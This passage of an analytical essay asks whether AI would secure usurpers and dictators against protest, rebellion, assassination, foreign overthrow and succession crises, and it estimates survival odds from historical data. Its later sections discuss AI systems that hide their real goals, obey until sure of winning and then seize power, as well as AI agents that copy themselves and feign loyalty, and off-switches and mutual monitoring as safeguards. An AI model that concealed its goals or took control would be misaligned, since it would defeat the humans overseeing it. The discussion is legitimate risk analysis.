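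AI could help either side in these contests. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that many people once expected social media to be good only for democracy. Protesters used it to organise and governments used it to repress them, and Roberts expects much the same of AI. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) also reject the assumption that AI simply favours autocracies, in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. The evidence on protest is much better than the evidence on the other threats.

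### Protest

The best evidence that AI protects rulers from protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After local unrest, governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and the extra purchases reduced later unrest. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which these purchases also help the country innovate, which presumably gives the police better tools to buy next time.

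A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes more broadly that AI policing entrenches authoritarian regimes. The Chinese study does not fully support this. The study's unrest data come from GDELT, a database built from news reports, and a local government that controls the streets better may also control the news better, so some of the measured fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. Even a real drop in local protests would not show that AI policing can prevent the rare uprising that threatens a ruler.

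Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI can't reliably prevent such uprisings, because any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold leads the police to harass many innocent people, who become angry, while a high one misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The problem is hard because serious opponents are rare. In one of their examples, one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat and the system is 99% accurate. The first row below applies those figures to a million people, 100 of whom are threats. The other two rows use invented figures.

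| System | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low threshold, 99% accurate | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| High threshold | 60 | 40 | 500 |
| Low threshold, then a second independent check, also 99% accurate | 98 | 2 | 100 |

With the low threshold, only about one flagged person in a hundred is a threat. In a country of 1.4 billion people, a system with the same error rate would flag about 14 million innocent people.

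Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", however powerful computers become, but a ruler doesn't need a perfect one. In the table's third row, a second check cuts the number of innocent people flagged by 99% but misses one more opponent. They also point out that human reviewers are slow and that alerts pile up, but better AI should ease this problem because AI analysts could review every alert. Real checks would do worse than the table suggests, because the second check would use much of the same data as the first, and a person who looked suspicious once would probably look suspicious again.

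Their other objections are stronger. People change their behaviour when they know a system is watching them. They wear masks, use coded language, leave their phones at home and move from public posts to private chats, so the model is always trained on what people used to do. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when the central government demands stability and exaggerating threats when it demands vigilance.

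*Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study that tested AI censorship in an experiment using data from China. The AI was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression. Frightened people say less of what they think, which leaves the model with less to learn from. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people started to say what they thought, and more data didn't easily fix the problem. The study covers censorship, not policing, but it suggests that a ruler's AI may work worst when a protest movement becomes dangerous.

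The main case in Anastasopoulos and Lian's article is China's covid policy. A health code on each resident's phone turned green, yellow or red, and the colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Some people had to quarantine because of a red code, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the covid controls, and some made political demands. On 7 December Beijing announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters.

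Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The case shows that a state with a huge surveillance system can fail to prevent a national protest, but it is a weak example of prediction error, because the Henan officials were abusing a tool that could keep people at home, not predicting anything. The economic cost of the controls was also pushing Beijing to drop them, so it is hard to say how much the protests achieved. Xi Jinping stayed in power, which is what matters for estimating a ruler's risk.

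A ruler can also benefit from surveillance that works badly, as long as people believe it works well. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People censor themselves in case they are being watched. But this means the ruler can't tell obedience from support, and the bluff weakens each time people see the system make an obvious mistake. A ruler who relied on it could be secure for years and then face a sudden crisis.

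### From watching people to stopping them

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, argues that even very good surveillance leaves the hardest part undone, because "seeing is not enforcing". Somebody still has to make the arrests and clear the streets, and a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. The number of people flagged is also a problem in itself. With the low threshold in the table, the system flags about 10,100 people per million. If two officers spent an hour checking each of them, the work would fill a 40-hour week for about 500 officers.

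Iran has tested both parts of the argument. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying it, and that in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979, in all 31 provinces. The regime survived that uprising by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

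The cameras didn't save Iran's regime, which supports Lian's claim that rulers still depend on coercion. Enough of its enforcers kept using force when the regime needed them, whereas Ceauşescu's army stopped after a few days in 1989. Henchmen can refuse, and sometimes that ends a regime, but a ruler who can find enough willing men doesn't need machines. Rulers have long recruited foreign fighters for this purpose.

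Surveillance may also make enforcers more compliant. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments use for surveillance, policing or targeting, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. It found that human oversight often failed because users did not properly carry out the checks they were supposed to make. The evidence came from public, mostly English-language information about secretive systems, and skipping a check is different from obeying an order to shoot. Still, the finding suggests that many officials would follow an AI system's recommendations without examining them closely.

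Machines that could make arrests and fire on crowds would remove Lian's problem. Forethought suggests a possible rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers, who could still refuse. The rule would be most useful if it were built into the weapons before anyone seized power, because a usurper would have good reason to drop it.

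AI might also increase the number of protesters. Veitch argues that authoritarian governments without fair elections often rely on economic growth for their legitimacy, and that AI will deliver growth partly by making workers redundant. That would leave more citizens disaffected, but they might have less leverage, because redundant workers can't hurt a government by going on strike. Whether this made the ruler safer would depend mostly on who enforced the government's orders.

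### Rebellion

Civil war is one of the clearest predictors in Sudduth and Bell's data that a dictator will fall to outsiders. In their main model, it multiplies the yearly odds of this by about 6.4, with a 95% range from 3.8 to 11.

The argument that AI would protect rulers from rebels is mostly about armies. An automated army wouldn't fall apart as Batista's did, because machines don't desert or sell their weapons. Forethought also expects AI systems that do research to speed up weapons development enormously, which would favour whoever controlled the most capable systems. No ruler has yet fought a rebellion with an army of machines, so there is no direct evidence for this forecast.

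Surveillance probably helps less against rebels than against protesters. It depends on cameras, phones and official records, which are common in cities but scarce where insurgents usually live. In Mali and Niger, the state has little presence in much of the countryside. Rebels also have stronger reasons than most people to leave their phones behind.

A ruler with an automated army could still lose it to a cyberattack. Forethought warns that someone with much better cyber capabilities than everyone else could disable some military AI systems and take over others, and that systems from a single developer could all share the same weakness. Human soldiers usually lose the will to fight unit by unit, which gives the ruler some warning. If every drone had the same flaw, a rebel group with help from a capable foreign state might overthrow the ruler without winning a battle. Buying from several developers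 would limit the damage, but a ruler in a poor country may find only one willing to sell.

### Assassination

Assassins removed 19 of the dictators in Sudduth and Bell's data, about one for every 190 years of rule. The count excludes killings that were part of a wider coup or conflict, so most of these assassins weren't trying to take over the government. They are hard to deter because they don't expect to fight the army, however strong it is.

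AI should help with one part of the problem, guarding the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it is good at identifying known people in controlled places, which is most of what guards at a palace gate do. Machines could also replace human guards, such as the one who killed Laurent Kabila.

Lone attackers would be hard to predict, even with AI. They have no organisation to infiltrate and may never discuss their plans with anyone. Such attacks are also so rare that a model would have very little data to learn from, and almost everyone it flagged would be harmless.

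Assassination attempts may also become more common. Elites already tend to turn to assassination once a dictator's personal power peaks, and AI that made coups impossible would push them further toward it. Killing a ruler would also achieve more if the army obeyed nobody else. None of the evidence measures how strong this shift would be, but an estimate that removes coups and leaves the risk of assassination unchanged probably overstates the ruler's security.

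### Overthrow by another state

Foreign powers removed 24 dictators in Sudduth and Bell's data. Just after losing an international conflict, a dictator's odds of being removed by a foreign power or assassinated are about 22 times as high as they would otherwise be, and the effect fades over time. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few cases, with a 95% range of about 7 to 70.

Forethought argues that very rapid AI development might make one country so dominant that people who seized power there could effectively control the rest of the world. Such a ruler would have little to fear from abroad, but every other ruler would face a more powerful foreign state than any that exists now. Forethought names the United States as the country at the frontier of AI, and possibly China in the future.

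Most usurpers would also have to rent their AI from abroad. Sudduth and Bell's list of foreign overthrows includes Yumjaagiin Tsedenbal of Mongolia in 1984 and Babrak Karmal of Afghanistan in 1986, who both depended on the Soviet Union and were replaced by it. A ruler whose police and army relied on a foreign supplier's AI could be similarly vulnerable, though the supplier might not need to send anyone. Withholding updates, or threatening to, could be enough to persuade the ruler to leave.

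Foreign patrons also protect their clients, as Russia protected Tiani in Niger, and a supplier that had invested heavily in a friendly ruler might defend him against rebels and rival officers. But a ruler who depends on a patron becomes much less safe if the two governments fall out.

Rulers with automated armies might also start more wars, though this is speculation. Sending machines instead of conscripts would leave fewer grieving families, so starting a war would be less politically risky at home. But defeat would still put the ruler's hold on power at risk, even if the army itself posed no threat.

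### Death with no settled successor

Natural deaths ended the rule of 53 of the 773 dictators, and failing health led another eight to resign. In Sudduth and Bell's model, being ten years older raises a dictator's yearly odds of dying in office by about 84%, of falling to outsiders by about half, and of falling to insiders by about 28%. A ruler whom AI kept in power for thirty years would reach ages at which all three risks are higher.

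Some successions go smoothly. When Forbes Burnham of Guyana died in office in 1985, Desmond Hoyte, from the same party, succeeded him and governed until 1992. But in Panama, officers had to settle the succession among themselves. Omar Torrijos, who had taken power in the coup of 1968, died in a plane crash in 1981. Fellow officers removed his successor, Florencio Flórez, within a year. Rubén Darío Paredes followed, and Noriega replaced him in 1983.

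A ruler with an automated army could name an heir for the machines to obey or leave the machines in charge. Naming an heir would tempt that person to move against the ruler. Forethought suggests that coup leaders might use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future, presumably even after their deaths. If the machines were left in charge, there would be no succession crisis, but the regime would depend entirely on whether the systems had correctly captured what the ruler wanted, and nobody would have the authority to correct them if they hadn't.

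### When the machines don't serve the ruler

AI researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend. In the Forethought study, Davidson and his co-authors concede that a coup using misaligned AI "might well temporarily succeed", until the AI systems seize power themselves. They mean systems that hide their real goals, since few people would attempt a coup with openly disobedient AI.

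This concession matters more for the ruler's prospects than its brief place in the study suggests. Plotters who notice that their AI is unreliable will tend to call off the coup, while those it has deceived will go ahead, so the rulers who come to power this way will include nearly everyone who wrongly trusted their AI. Human plotters also sometimes go ahead because they mistakenly trust each other, but human allies who turn on a new ruler still have to recruit other people, which an AI might not need to do.

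Veitch argues more broadly that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents can copy themselves and move across borders, where the police can't follow. Threats of prison don't work on them, and he thinks they could only imitate loyalty to a party or a nation. His argument rests on what AI agents are like and how states keep order, and he gives no example of an autocracy that AI has weakened in any of these ways.

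Part of Veitch's argument is too strong. A ruler needs a machine to behave loyally every time, whether or not it feels loyal, and the owner of a system that stays under control has better tools than punishment, such as retraining it or switching it off. The argument works best for systems that have already escaped control, but it is hard for a ruler to know beforehand whether his system will stay under control.

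The obvious protections would again expose the ruler to threats from people. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that is under human control and works without relying on the AI's own judgement. A ruler could keep the only switch, but anyone who got hold of it could quickly disarm the regime. Forethought also points out that several developers with similar capabilities could use their AI systems to monitor one another's. A ruler who put all AI development into one project, to keep it away from rivals, would lose that check.

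Nobody can estimate this risk from the historical record, because no human ruler has yet lost power to a machine. Forethought gives no probability for it either. Anyone who includes it in an estimate has to assume its size.

### Adjusting the estimate

If AI ended every coup and legal removal and changed nothing else, 38% of the forced removals in Sudduth and Bell's data would remain (102 of 270). Cutting Zhu's rate for coup leaders to 38% gives 2.8 forced removals per 100 years in power, and a 56% chance of going twenty years without one. (The rounder assumption that insiders carry out two-thirds of removals gives about 60%.)

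This is a rough guide, partly because the 270 include every kind of dictator. Usurpers may face less danger from outsiders, and more from their own side, than dictators in general. Sudduth and Bell list 45 leaders who came in by coup or rebellion in South America, Honduras, El Salvador, Nicaragua and Panama. Of these, 19 were forced out, 17 through coups or legal removals and two through protests. By that measure, AI that ended coups would remove 89% of the danger. But eight of the 19 were in Bolivia, and these countries have seen far fewer successful rebellions and foreign invasions than some other regions, so the figure for usurpers in general is probably lower.

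The 38% also describes the risk in a given year, and a ruler who is safe from coups has more years in which something else can happen. By the end of the data, 270 of the dictators had lost power by force, 386 had left voluntarily and 53 had died. If the 168 who fell to coups and legal removals had stayed on and later left in the same proportions as everyone else, about 32 of them would have fallen to protesters, rebels, assassins or foreign states. Together with the 102 who did fall in those ways, that makes 134, about half of the original 270. Leaving out the placeholders, who mostly left quickly and willingly, raises this only slightly.

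The effect is larger for a ruler who never intends to leave. If nobody resigned either, and the other yearly risks stayed the same, about two-thirds of dictators would eventually fall to one of the outside threats, and the rest would die in office. They would last much longer on average, but more of them would lose power to force than do now.

The next table shows how the yearly rate and the twenty-year figure change under other assumptions. Each row starts from Zhu's rate for coup leaders and, unless noted, divides it among the threats in the proportions found in Sudduth and Bell's 270 removals.

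| Assumption | Forced removals per 100 years in power | Share of the present risk | Chance of 20 years without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI changes nothing | 7.5 | 100% | 21% |
| AI ends half of coups and legal removals | 5.2 | 69% | 35% |
| AI ends all of them | 2.8 | 38% | 56% |
| It also halves protests' and rebels' successes | 2.0 | 27% | 67% |
| It ends protests' and rebels' successes as well | 1.2 | 16% | 79% |
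| It ends coups, but assassinations and foreign overthrows double | 4.0 | 54% | 44% |
| It ends coups, and usurpers fall as they did in the 45 Latin American cases | 0.8 | 11% | 85% |
| It ends coups, but the AI itself adds a 2% yearly risk | 4.8 | 64% | 37% |

If AI stops only half of coups, because a few commanders or engineers can still turn the systems against the ruler, the chance of lasting twenty years falls from 56% to 35%. Better control of crowds and rebels would raise the chance by about as much. Doubling the rarer threats lowers it by 12 points, so even a fairly strong shift towards assassination wouldn't cancel the benefit of ending coups.

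The last row is the hardest to fill in. A 2% yearly chance that the machines, or somebody who secretly controls them, take over would wipe out more than half of the gain in the twenty-year figure. The ruler would be worse off than an ordinary coup leader only if the chance reached about 63% over the twenty years. A constant yearly risk may also be the wrong model. Most usurpers who survive their first few years are safer than they were at the start, so their time in office is useful evidence of how safe they are. But systems hiding their goals would wait until they were sure of winning, so a decade of perfect obedience would be very weak evidence that the ruler was safe.
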